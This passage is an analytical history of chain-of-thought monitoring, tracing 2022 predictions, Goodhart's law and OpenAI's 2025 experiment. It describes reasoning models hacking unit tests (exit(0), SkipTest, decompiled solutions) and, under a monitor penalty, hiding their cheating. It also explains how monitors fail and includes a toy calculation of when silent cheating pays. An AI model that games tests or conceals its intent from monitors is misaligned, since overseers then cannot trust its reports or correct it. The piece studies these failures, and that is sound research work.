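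Roger compared one pass through the network to human intuition, which is fast and hard to inspect, and the chain of thought to deliberate thinking. Intuition and a single pass can each involve only a limited number of consecutive steps. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so a thought that comes to mind in 200 milliseconds can involve only about 200 steps in a row. GPT-3, with 96 layers, performs a few hundred consecutive matrix multiplications for each token. He thought that planning to deceive people takes many more steps than this, because the planner has to imagine in detail how they would react. A model would therefore have to do the planning in its text.

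He illustrated this with a person who wants to deceive some five-year-olds. This would normally be easy, but it would be extremely hard if the children could read all of the person's thoughts from the start, because they would notice the first thought about how to get around them.

A model might try to hide its plan in innocent-looking text, a practice called steganography. Roger thought this unlikely in a model that had only learned to predict human writing. Hardly any human writing contains reasoning in a code that nobody can decipher, so the model would have no such code to copy. It would have to think of a reason to hide something and invent a way to do it. This too takes many steps, which the model would need to hide before it had invented a way to hide them.

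He hoped that people could use the first human-level GPTs for safety research while monitoring their thoughts. If a model occasionally thought about murdering someone, its operators could restart it. If it often did, they would have good evidence to justify shutting it off and to persuade governments to stop anyone from building AGI.

But Roger limited the forecast to models trained only to predict text. He expected reinforcement learning to make models' thoughts opaque. He was thinking mainly of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. If the ratings cover only the final answer, nothing requires the reasoning to remain understandable to humans. If they also cover the reasoning, the model has an incentive to hide things in it. This was an early form of the 2025 warning. He added that models could learn hidden codes from one another,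 because developers would train new models on text written by older ones.

Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning, don't meet this condition. Roger's argument about serial steps has held up well, and in his talk Korbak gives a version of it as the first reason to expect that chains of thought can be monitored. But anyone who accepted Roger's whole argument in 2022 would have expected R1's reasoning to become hard to read, and it mostly didn't.

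Roger's expectation was partly right. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reports that three models trained on outcomes, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably easier to read, but they are not a clean test of his idea because some had received training that affected the reasoning directly.

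According to *the unintelligibility is ours* (2026), excerpts from the reasoning of several OpenAI models also contain strange uses of words such as "marinade" and "illusions". The safety lab Apollo Research found that only 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were in non-Latin scripts, though that was about 34 times GPT-5's share of 0.016%. Reinforcement learning seems to have pushed some chains of thought in the direction Roger expected, but not nearly as far.

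He listed several ways in which he could be wrong. Models trained to predict text might never reach AGI, or might hide significant information by default. A model might also find both a reason and a method for hiding its thoughts within a single pass. He was more confident that models without a chain of thought would remain really bad at tasks that people can't do by intuition, even with a lot of training. GPT-6 Astra's success in 2026 on long contest problems with no written working counts against this claim and against the rest of his argument, which relies on single passes being weak.

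### Who was surprised

People looking back tend to say that the whole field was surprised, as Korbak does in his talk. In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen describes years in which each new GPT was more capable and harder to understand than the last, until the trend reversed "almost by accident". Some texts from the time support these retrospective accounts. Soares had little hope for plans that relied on readable thoughts, and item 33 is consistent with his view. The commenter who expected end-to-end models to win was describing a general trend in AI rather than a MIRI doctrine.

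However, texts written at the time show that the field disagreed. In June 2022, Christiano put the odds on imitating human thought at about even. Lanham and the researchers at Ought considered readable reasoning promising enough to work on, and Roger expected it by default in one kind of model. Korbak is probably right about the time he was recalling, before language models could write a coherent page. But by late 2022, anyone who followed language models had seen them reason in text, and the open question was whether this would last as they became more powerful.

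None of these writers, optimist or pessimist, predicted that the strongest models would learn to reason through reinforcement learning on their answers and that people would still be able to read most of the reasoning. The pessimists had more reason to be surprised. Yudkowsky doubted that human-readable material was enough to make a powerful system. Lanham thought developers would have to work to make the reasoning trustworthy, and Roger thought reinforcement learning would spoil it.

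In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, opacity mostly belonged to Lakatos's protective belt. He wrote in "AGI Ruin" that practically all of the danger came from having to succeed on the first try with a system capable of killing everyone. That claim doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the system's thoughts. In item 26 he argued that knowing a weaker AI was planning to kill people wouldn't tell anyone how to build a stronger one that wasn't. In item 31 he argued that an AI that understood its situation could choose its visible outputs to deceive. He published these arguments before any reasoning model existed, so he can't have invented them to explain away readable reasoning.

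If Yudkowsky would have been almost as worried about an AI whose plans people could read, then readable plans are weak evidence against his main claims, and continued opacity would have been weak evidence for them. Readable plans matter more to people who worried that an AI could plot for months without anyone being able to see it. Opacity was part of their argument, so they had good reason to become less worried when models began to write their plans down.

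## From Goodhart's law to hidden reasoning

The warning that models would learn to hide their reasoning draws on an idea from economics. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a government might notice that prices rise faster when some measure of the money supply grows faster. If it tries to control prices by restricting that measure, banks and their customers can move money into forms that the measure leaves out.

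The social scientist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social statistics a few years earlier. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's because it allows no exceptions, whereas he described a tendency.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

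In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to make the idea more precise for policymakers and AI researchers. Scott Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI, had already proposed four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy, a measure that stands in for a goal, makes the proxy stop tracking the goal.

In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later text on the foundations of AI safety, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Height correlates with skill, but the tallest candidates will usually be less skilled than their height suggests. If skill and error vary equally, on average only half of any advantage on the proxy reflects skill. Picking taller players still improves the team, but by less than you hoped.

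The extremal kind occurs when optimization leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a gale that exceeds its design limits. *Embedded Agency* says this kind is harder to anticipate, because a system's behavior changes sharply as it is scaled up.

In the causal kind of Goodhart's law, the person in charge changes the measure without changing what it measures, as when a teacher raises everyone's grades without teaching them anything more.

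The adversarial kind involves someone else with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. Dead cobras had been a sign of successful hunting as long as nobody bred the snakes, but the reward made breeding a second important cause of dead cobras.

This is the closest match for a monitor that penalizes chains of thought. The developer wants a model that doesn't intend to cheat, and the proxy is a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating. A mention appears only if the model is planning to cheat and writes such plans down. Before anyone penalizes the text, the model has no particular reason to omit its plans, and writing them down may help it carry them out, so a clean chain of thought is fairly good evidence that it isn't planning to cheat. A penalty can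 change what the model writes without changing what it plans. If that happens, a clean chain of thought is much weaker evidence.

Unlike the cobra breeders, who acted deliberately, a model in training may learn to hide its cheating without intending to. Training makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely. If some attempts happen to combine a successful cheat with harmless-looking text, training will favor them even if the model has never thought about the monitor. This is closer to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law, since optimization has moved the model towards a combination that used to be rare. The result for the developer is the same either way, but only deliberate hiding requires a model that understands its situation.

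### Early gains and later losses

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models predate reasoning models. Developers who train a model on human preferences can't ask a person to rate every output, so they train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer. They then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effects of too much of this optimization.

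Human ratings are expensive, so the three OpenAI researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. Then they optimized a language model against one of the small reward models and recorded both that model's scores and the gold scores.

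They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score from the small reward model. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The gold reward closely followed these formulas:

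best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. In the formula for best-of-n, the gain grows in proportion to d and the loss in proportion to d². The gain is larger at first, but the loss must eventually overtake it. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance.

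As an invented example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Keeping the best of about 150 answers gives a d of 2, where the gold reward peaks at 1. Keeping the best of 60,000 gives a d of about 3.2, and the gold reward falls to 0.66, even though the small reward model scores the chosen answer higher. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward also rises and then falls, but it falls more gradually.

Gao and colleagues thought the extremal kind was mostly responsible for the losses. Early in the process, the high-scoring answers resemble those the small reward model learned from, and it usually scores them accurately. If longer answers were always better in that data, it will have learned to reward length, and the language model will eventually produce answers that are far too long. Under their assumptions about the noise, random error of the regressional kind would make the gold reward rise more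 slowly than the proxy but never fall, so it can't explain the losses.

Two of their findings complicate the usual account of more capable AI. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, so a better measure helped. And a language model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion, though comparing only two sizes gives weak evidence. The researchers also said their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and their formulas might stop working for models that could.

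Other researchers have since extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 curves as its closest experimental precedent.

A monitor that reads chains of thought also makes mistakes, so the curves give some reason to expect that penalties based on its judgments will reduce cheating at first and do damage later. The curves don't show that the damage would take the form of hidden intentions, because the experiments didn't use reasoning models and measured only the quality of the answers.

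### A toy calculation

A small calculation helps to show when a penalty on reasoning would lead to obfuscation, which means that the model goes on misbehaving but its chain of thought no longer reveals the intent. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a model can approach a hard programming task in one of three ways. It can work honestly, cheat and write down what it is doing, or cheat silently. The developer gives it a reward of

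chance of success − L × chance that the monitor flags it

where L is the size of the penalty.

| Approach | Chance of success | Chance of a flag | Reward if L = 0 | Reward if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Open cheating | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| Silent cheating | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Without a penalty, open cheating earns the most reward. It succeeds slightly more often than silent cheating because the model can use the text as working memory. With a penalty of L = 1, open cheating becomes the worst choice and silent cheating the best. The developer sees flags almost disappear and may conclude that the model has become honest, although it still cheats and succeeds nearly as often as before.

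Even a small penalty makes silent cheating more rewarding than open cheating: 0.9 − 0.95L falls below 0.8 − 0.1L when L is about 0.12. Silent cheating then stays ahead of honest work until L reaches 5. Above that, honest work wins because the monitor still catches one silent cheat in ten, so in this example a moderate penalty is worse than a huge one.

That solution depends on the monitor never flagging honest work. If it also flagged honest work a tenth of the time, the penalty would reduce both rewards equally, and silent cheating would still earn 0.5 more than honest work, however large L became. Real monitors raise false alarms, so developers shouldn't count on a bigger penalty to solve the problem.

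Suppose instead that silent cheating succeeds only 0.2 of the time. With L = 1 it earns 0.1, while honest work earns 0.3 and open cheating still earns −0.05. Honest work now earns the most, as the developer intended, even though the monitor is just as imperfect as before and the developer has optimized against it just as hard. Goodhart's law alone therefore doesn't imply obfuscation. Training will produce obfuscation only if the model has a hidden way to cheat, that way earns more reward than honesty, and training finds it.

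Whether a model has a hidden way to cheat depends on how much reasoning the cheat needs. A model could add the four lines that cache a delivery route without writing much about why, but a long plan to mislead several people would be harder to carry out without notes. This point comes from Roger's 2022 argument about consecutive steps, and it implies that obfuscation should become easier as models get better at reasoning without text. A model could also write its plan in innocent-looking words and still use the text as working memory.

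Whether silent cheating is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. In the example with L = 1, it must succeed more than 40% of the time to beat honest work. That threshold rises as the model gets better at doing the task honestly, so greater ability can also favor honest work over hiding.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model produces at least occasionally. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 questions with 16 attempts at each, the same number of attempts per question that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. If the model cheats silently once in 100,000 attempts, the chance of this happening at least once is about 80%. If it does so once in ten million, the chance is under 2%. But a single occurrence can have a large effect. Under DeepSeek's scoring formula, if 15 attempts earn the same low reward and one earns more, that one scores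 about +3.87 and the others about −0.26 each.

The model may not need to find a complete method by chance either. An openly cheating attempt with slightly vaguer wording might escape the monitor slightly more often, and training could build on that. OpenAI took some reassurance from tests in which models could barely control their chains of thought when told to, but GPT-6 Astra has since weakened it. Training can also teach a model things that it can't do on request.

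### From June 2022 to September 2024

Yudkowsky stated the general idea in item 27 of "AGI Ruin": "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He wrote that when developers optimize against a detector of unaligned thoughts, meaning thoughts at odds with what people want from the AI, they select partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

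He wrote this in June 2022, more than two years before the first public reasoning model. The surrounding items are about understanding a network's internal numbers, so he was probably thinking of a detector that reads those. But his wording covers any detector, including a language model that reads text. It also allows for some benefit from the pressure, which people who quote only the last sentence tend to miss. He didn't say how large each part would be.

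About two months later, Lanham applied the idea to chains of thought when explaining why she was wary of training a model to reason acceptably. Such training, she wrote, might amount to optimizing against the developers' tool for understanding the model. Developers could also use the same checks to block answers whose reasoning looked bad. Blocking an answer doesn't change the model, so it creates no such optimization pressure unless developers also train on the blocked cases.

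Roger's November post came closest to the reasoning in the toy calculation. He argued that if feedback covers the chain of thought, a model gets more reward by secretly using the text to work with information its overseers don't want it to use, provided that information is useful. This proviso is the condition that hiding must increase reward. He compared such hidden reasoning with human self-deception, which he thought people learn partly because they lie better when they don't know they are lying.

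One commenter on Lanham's proposal, like Roger, expected that rewarding only the final answer would also make reasoning opaque. The commenter thought that penalizing a model for straying from ordinary language would preserve only the appearance of human reasoning. By 2025, researchers were advising developers to reward answers without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning, which Roger and this commenter would have expected to make it opaque too.

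OpenAI acted on the concern about direct pressure when it released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. Users saw a summary of the model's reasoning but not the original text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company might later want to monitor the reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating a user. For this to work, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". The company also didn't want to show users reasoning it had not trained to be acceptable.

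Hiding the reasoning from users removes one source of pressure to train it. If customers can read every thought, each rude or alarming one becomes a product problem, and the obvious fix is to train such thoughts away. But OpenAI also gave user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the reasoning, and rivals who could read it could have trained their own models on it. OpenAI did not rank these reasons in 2024. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the main purpose had been to protect the reasoning from supervision, and that preventing such copying was secondary. He helped lead the work, so he is in a position to know, but he was writing two years later, as an executive of a company that had also benefited commercially from the decision.

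In the safety section of the 2024 announcement, OpenAI also wrote that integrating its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach a model human values. OpenAI may have taught the model to reason about the rules without penalizing thoughts that broke them, but the announcement doesn't explain this. It is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI thought about supervising reasoning, but weaker evidence of exactly how it trained o1-preview.

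The announcement appeared six months before OpenAI published the first direct test of penalties on a reasoning model's thoughts, but the company could already have seen a model hide something in an unpublished experiment. According to Pachocki, its researchers had promising reasoning models by mid-2023 and understood from the beginning that monitoring them might be important. What Yudkowsky, Lanham and Roger wrote in 2022 is better evidence that the concern came before any such result, because there were no reasoning models to observe then.

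### The general claim and the advice to developers

In 2022, these writers claimed that training against a detector of bad thoughts will partly select for bad thoughts that escape it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) made a more specific claim. It recommended against putting strong optimization pressure directly on the chains of thought of the most advanced models, after an experiment in which a model kept cheating despite penalties, but with its intent hidden.

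The specific claim depends on several assumptions that don't follow from the general one. Reasoning models must write down enough of their intentions for the text to be worth protecting, which is what surprised people. The pressure that developers would realistically use must be enough to cause hiding, and hidden cheating must earn reward in the training tasks. Rewarding only the answers must also leave the text reasonably informative, which Roger had doubted.

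A developer could accept the general claim and still reject the advice. It might think that better behavior is worth some loss of visibility into the model's reasoning, or that its monitor is good enough to remain effective. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that supervising a model's reasoning has been proposed as a way to improve safety, and that future research might show this to be the right approach even if it makes monitoring less reliable.

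The general claim is also older. It dates from 2022, and by the end of that year Lanham and Roger had both applied it to chains of thought. OpenAI published its advice about frontier models together with an experiment, so the experiment's result doesn't count as a successful prediction of that advice. Any credit for predicting the result belongs to the general claim, subject to the conditions stated with it. There were few of these, and none of the three said how strong a penalty would have to be or how well a model would have to cheat without writing out its reasoning.

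### Whether Goodhart's law could ever fail

A critic can object that Goodhart's law is too general to be proven wrong. If a penalty makes a model behave better, a defender can call that the early gain. If the model later starts to hide its cheating, the defender can call that the later loss, and if it never does, the defender can say the pressure was too weak. Item 27 has the same problem, because a mixture of better thoughts and better-hidden thoughts is compatible with nearly any outcome.

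Some specialists share the worry about vagueness. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that people have applied the law so widely that it may no longer be clear what the term means. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that the regressional kind merely describes the unavoidable error in any imperfect measure, which is irrelevant if the law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. With four kinds to choose from, people can easily find a label for almost any disappointing result.

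More exact versions of the law can fail, however. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a simple model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the law is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the law becomes strong, and among the highest-scoring options, higher scores go with worse results. So whether optimization does harm depends on a feature of the errors that researchers can sometimes measure.

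Goodhart's law can do almost no harm when the proxy's error is known to be small for every possible policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this case from one where the error only looks small on tested examples. Suppose the proxy never differs from the goal by more than 0.01, whatever the model does. The option with the highest proxy score can then be at most 0.02 worse than the best option, because the proxy could overrate the first by 0.01 and underrate the second by 0.01. This limit holds however hard the proxy is optimized. Nobody has a monitor with such a guarantee, but the example shows that not every measure has to fail under optimization pressure.

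Gao and colleagues also risked being wrong about their formula for best-of-n sampling, which they proposed after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested with up to 60,000. The curve could have flattened or turned up again, but it followed the formula well.

For chains of thought, the toy calculation suggests comparable tests. Obfuscation should become rarer as cheating requires more written reasoning, and as the reward for honest work approaches the reward for cheating. If experimenters varied these two factors and obfuscation didn't change, that would count against the explanation based on incentives. Such an experiment would be a severe test in Mayo's sense, but another example of a measure failing under pressure would not.

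This reply works better as a defense of the theory than of the texts of 2022. The prediction could have been proved wrong only if its conditions were stated before the result, and the early writers mostly stated just the slogan. Roger's proviso about useful information is an exception, so a fair critic should give him some credit for it and give item 27 less.

### What ordinary machine learning already implied

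The other objection is that the prediction, though real, did not belong to AI risk theory. Competent engineers know that a model trained hard against a learned judge tends to find the judge's mistakes. They also know about overfitting, which Gao and colleagues and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treat as a case of Goodhart's law. An engineer who had never worried about human extinction could have worked out that penalizing incriminating sentences might remove the sentences and leave the cheating.

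This objection is mostly right. If AI risk theory and ordinary machine learning both gave obfuscation an 80% chance, observing it would leave the odds between them unchanged. It would favor both of them four to one over an optimistic view that gave it a 20% chance. These figures are invented, and nobody recorded real ones in advance.

Defenders can reply that the engineers who could have made this prediction mostly didn't write it down, while people worried about AI risk did. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) presented Garrabrant's four mechanisms four years before "AGI Ruin", and *Embedded Agency* treated them as part of the problem of giving an AI the right goals. When language models began to reason in text, people with this background quickly asked what would happen if developers trained against the text. In Lakatos's terms, the positive heuristic had led them to a good problem. The division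 between the two groups is also somewhat artificial, since Leo Gao, who measured the curves in 2022, later co-authored *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's paper on penalizing bad thoughts.

That reply supports the field's judgment about which problems matter, but it doesn't make the field's more alarming claims more probable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that the failure of a proxy "falls short of establishing an existential outcome". Getting from a model that hides a shortcut in a programming test to a permanent catastrophe takes further arguments about what goals such models would have and whether people could stop them or recover. Obfuscation is relevant to whether people could stop them or recover because it removes a way of noticing trouble, but the rest of the argument needs other support.

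An engineer can explain hidden reasoning entirely by the training process, which rewarded attempts that happened to look clean. Many AI risk writers expect that a sufficiently capable model will also hide its plans without being trained to, because it understands that it is being watched and has aims that its developers would oppose. This is the deliberate version of adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to show. Evidence of it would favor AI risk theory over ordinary machine learning, whereas both views can explain a model that was trained by penalties to keep its cheating out of the text.

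## OpenAI's March 2025 experiment on penalizing bad thoughts

On March 10, 2025, OpenAI published the first direct test of penalizing a reasoning model for thinking about cheating. Bowen Baker and colleagues had first used a monitor only to watch a model during training. It caught so much cheating that they asked whether it could also stop it. When they made the monitor part of the reward, the model cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

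### Watching a model cheat

The monitored model was in the same class as OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and was still in training. In each task, it received a partly written program and instructions to make all the unit tests pass. A unit test runs one piece of a program and checks the result. The model alternated between writing a chain of thought and taking actions, such as opening a file or changing code. It could pass the tests by finishing the program or by interfering with the tests.

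During training, the model found two ways of interfering that worked on nearly every task. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the paper, Zvi Mowshowitz identified them as exit(0), which ends a program immediately and reports success, and raising SkipTest, which makes the testing software skip a test. Each trick spread until Baker's team noticed it and fixed the bugs that allowed it.

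Other hacks were specific to a particular task. The model once found compiled files that someone had accidentally left in place and decompiled them to get the solution. Another time it wrote code to search the project for the test file and find the value needed to pass it. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a case in which the model replaced 19 project files with non-functional duplicates until all the tests passed.

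The monitor was GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI had not trained to reason at length. Baker's team gave it a simple prompt and tested two versions, one that received only the monitored model's actions, such as code changes and commands, and one that also received its chain of thought.

Recall, the share of real hacks that a monitor catches, is the natural measure for comparing the two monitors. OpenAI's chart of the two widespread hacks separates instances that both monitors caught from those that only one caught. The monitor that read the reasoning caught many that the action monitor missed, while those that only the action monitor caught are barely visible on the chart. Reading the reasoning therefore improved recall a lot.

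Mowshowitz wondered why the action monitor hadn't done better, since both tricks are short and easy to spot. But programmers also have legitimate uses for them, such as skipping a test when a database it needs isn't installed, so the monitor may have judged the model's changes legitimate. It had less reason to do so when it could read "Let's hack" just before the change.

A comparison like this can't include hacks that neither the monitors nor the researchers noticed. If the model sometimes cheated without mentioning it or leaving anything suspicious in the code, both versions would look better than they were.

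### Adding the monitor to the reward

Baker's team then trained an agent that received a lower reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. They compared it with a baseline agent trained without the penalty.

OpenAI's researchers needed to know how often each agent cheated, including when the monitor missed it. According to Mowshowitz, they built a toy task for this purpose, a "honeypot" with a weakness that allowed one simple hack. The hack was very easy to detect by other means, so they could compare how often the agents cheated with how often the monitor flagged it. Developers usually cannot make this comparison because they have no second measure of cheating.

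In this stage the monitor read only the agent's chain of thought, not its actions, because Baker's team wanted to study pressure on the reasoning by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that the hacks shown could go undetected only because of this restriction, since anyone who looked at the code would have seen that the tests no longer tested anything.

OpenAI's charts show three quantities over training: good solutions reached without cheating, cheating that the monitor caught, and cheating that it missed. The penalized agent began cheating later than the baseline agent, cheated less often, and completed more tasks honestly. But the monitor caught almost none of the penalized agent's cheating.

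This would mislead a developer who had only the monitor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the baseline agent cheats in 400 of 1,000 attempts and the monitor flags 380 of them, while the penalized agent cheats in 200 of 1,000 and the monitor flags 10. Cheating has fallen by half, but undetected cheating has risen from 20 attempts to 190. The developer sees only that flags have fallen by 97%, and might reasonably conclude that the penalty had nearly solved the problem.

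In this example, the penalty halves the cheating from 400 cases to 200, but it also removes information the developer could use to end it. Without the penalty, the developer can read 380 chains of thought that admit to cheating, find the bug the agent is exploiting, and fix it, as Baker's team did with exit(0) and SkipTest. The penalty would still be the better choice if the developer intended to use the agent immediately and could do nothing about the cheating.

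### Improvement first, hiding later

According to a passage of the paper that Mowshowitz quotes, the penalty brought "a strict improvement" at relatively low levels of optimization. The agent became more capable and hacked no more than the baseline agent. Further into training, it learned to fool the monitor and performed hacks without explicitly reasoning about them.

In the paper's description, penalizing bad thoughts helps at first and backfires with more training, so an agent could go from light to strong pressure without any change to the penalty. A developer who chose a small penalty and then trained for much longer might still see it backfire. People often summarize the finding as "light pressure helps and strong pressure backfires", which is easy to misread as a statement about the size of the penalty.

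Mowshowitz explained the order by how hard each behavior is to find. At first the agent cheats and gets caught. It soon learns to avoid the penalty by not cheating, which takes no special skill. Fooling the monitor earns more reward, since the agent also gets credit for passing the tests, but it takes longer to learn. This fits the toy calculation, where training could reinforce silent cheating only after the agent had tried it.

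The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The agent might have been able to cheat silently from the start, and this behavior might have just become more common during training. Knowing how often unflagged cheating occurred in the first few rounds of training would help distinguish the two explanations.

Mowshowitz noticed that after a while both agents got worse at solving the task without cheating. The penalty seems to have delayed this decline without preventing it, because undetected cheating was still the best way to earn reward.

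Baker's team also tried using the monitor as a filter after training, a method called rejection sampling. The agent makes several attempts, and the developer throws away those that the monitor flags. This resembles Lanham's suggestion of blocking bad answers without training on them. The team described the comparison between the two uses of the monitor as mixed, and Mowshowitz read it as showing that filtering didn't help much.

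### The monitorability tax

OpenAI advised developers against strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought, but wrote that light pressure can produce models that are more capable and better behaved. It advised "extreme caution" even with light supervision, because developers will find it hard to measure when a model begins to hide its intentions.

The flags disappear whether an agent becomes honest or learns to hide its intent, so a developer can't safely count on stopping the penalties just before the hiding begins. This is a stronger argument against penalties than the claim that they never work.

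A developer who follows this advice gives up whatever improvement the penalty would have brought, a loss the paper calls a "monitorability tax", but keeps a chain of thought that a monitor can use. OpenAI called the improvement small and judged that it might not be worth losing an effective way to monitor the model.

Untrained reasoning may also be unfit for users to see, so OpenAI suggested that a separate model could summarize it or clean it up. Mowshowitz added that every token of reasoning costs money, so companies will want to shorten it. He thought training for shorter reasoning wasn't so dangerous on a small scale, because it doesn't obviously teach a model to hide anything.

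Developers also can't remove the pressure completely by keeping the monitor out of the reward. When Baker's team fixed bugs that the monitor had found, they removed the hacks it detected and left any that it missed. The team warned that this might slowly push a model towards hacks that the monitor misses. They had found no evidence of this effect but thought it needed more research. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* later reported that penalizing only a model's output can also indirectly obscure its reasoning.

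Baker also co-wrote the July 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked the whole industry to consider how its decisions affect monitorability.

### How the first readers took it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known forecasters of AI, was delighted. He thought people were living in a "golden era" in which they could mostly tell what their AIs were thinking. He wrote that the first step towards prolonging it was to avoid ending it abruptly by training chains of thought to look nice. For him the main benefit was scientific, because researchers could compare what a company trained a model to value with the reasoning that resulted.

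Kokotajlo didn't expect readable reasoning to last. He predicted that within a few years researchers would probably discover that much more reinforcement learning turns chains of thought into an alien language, and that models perform better when they reason in vectors instead of words. Companies would then have to give up readable reasoning or fall behind, unless they all agreed to keep it. He expected most or all of them to give it up.

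Mowshowitz was less sure that the technology was heading that way, and he thought companies had selfish reasons to pay for readable reasoning. He argued that making an important task 10% more reliable would often justify paying several times as much to run it. Like Kokotajlo, he had little confidence that companies would coordinate if the pressure to abandon readable reasoning became too great.

His title refers to the rule that developers should train only on what a model produces, and never on anything learned from the methods they use to see how it produced it. He states this rule much more strictly than OpenAI did. He also wrote that remarkably little pressure had turned out to be "too much". OpenAI did write that direct pressure can "quickly" lead to hidden cheating, but one experiment on a toy task doesn't show how much pressure would cause it in a company's own training. Redwood Research,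 in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), was still asking how much training it takes before weak pressure does damage.

Several readers were more surprised by OpenAI's recommendation than by the result. Yudkowsky wrote that the recommendation showed more wisdom than he had expected from the company, where he thought people would remove the visible signs of the problem. Mowshowitz said that he "already assumed roughly this result" and was only modestly surprised that models were already doing it. Claims to have expected a result are easy to make afterwards, but Yudkowsky, at least, had published the general idea in 2022.

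Yo Shavit, who worked on policy at OpenAI, reacted very differently. He wrote that the results had overhauled his thinking about alignment, and that risks from misaligned models were arising much earlier than people expected. So the result was not obvious even to someone who worked on these questions at the company that ran the experiment.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the most important finding was that training against a static monitor will probably produce a model that hides its cheating. His wording leaves open whether updating the monitor as the model changes would work better. Mowshowitz thought it would make essentially no difference. Baker's experiment didn't compare the two kinds of monitor, so it can't settle the question.

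Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that developers should probably leave chains of thought alone, but worried that people would treat this as a complete solution. A sufficiently smart and deceptive model could keep its plans out of the text even if nobody had penalized it for writing them down. Kokotajlo listed the same possibility as a question for further research. Baker's experiment covered only cases where the reward itself encouraged the model to hide its plans.

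The penalized agent did cheat less and solve more tasks honestly, but short summaries of the experiment soon left out this early improvement. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly digest of research, described the outcome as obfuscation "rather than genuine alignment", and The Decoder's report gave a similar impression. Readers who remember only the hiding will think the result fits the slogan better than it does.

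### Whether the idea came from Goodhart's law

OpenAI's announcement introduces reward hacking with everyday examples, such as people who claim subsidies meant for others or lie about their birthday to get free cake at a restaurant. Baker's team then asks whether developers could use the monitor to suppress hacks, since it is so good at finding them. The team did not present the experiment as a test of AI risk theory, and the announcement mentions neither Goodhart's law nor any earlier writer on the dangers of AI.

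They certainly knew the general idea, since Leo Gao was one of them. Their paper also includes a version of the cobra story, set in Hanoi in 1902, where the government paid for rat tails and people started farming rats.

Readers connected the result to the older texts. Mikhail Samin compared it to item 27 of "AGI Ruin" and wrote that OpenAI had found more evidence of what Yudkowsky had warned about. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended the essay in June 2022 as "important and well worth reading", though he disagreed with plenty of it. OpenAI's leadership therefore knew of the essay, but this doesn't show that anyone designed the experiment because of it.

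Kokotajlo wrote that people in internal discussions at OpenAI had speculated since 2023, and probably earlier, that training away bad thoughts would produce hidden bad thoughts. If he remembers correctly, they made this prediction about two years before the company published a test of it. But he wrote this after seeing the result. OpenAI also had promising reasoning models by mid-2023, so the discussions may have drawn on early observations as well as theory.

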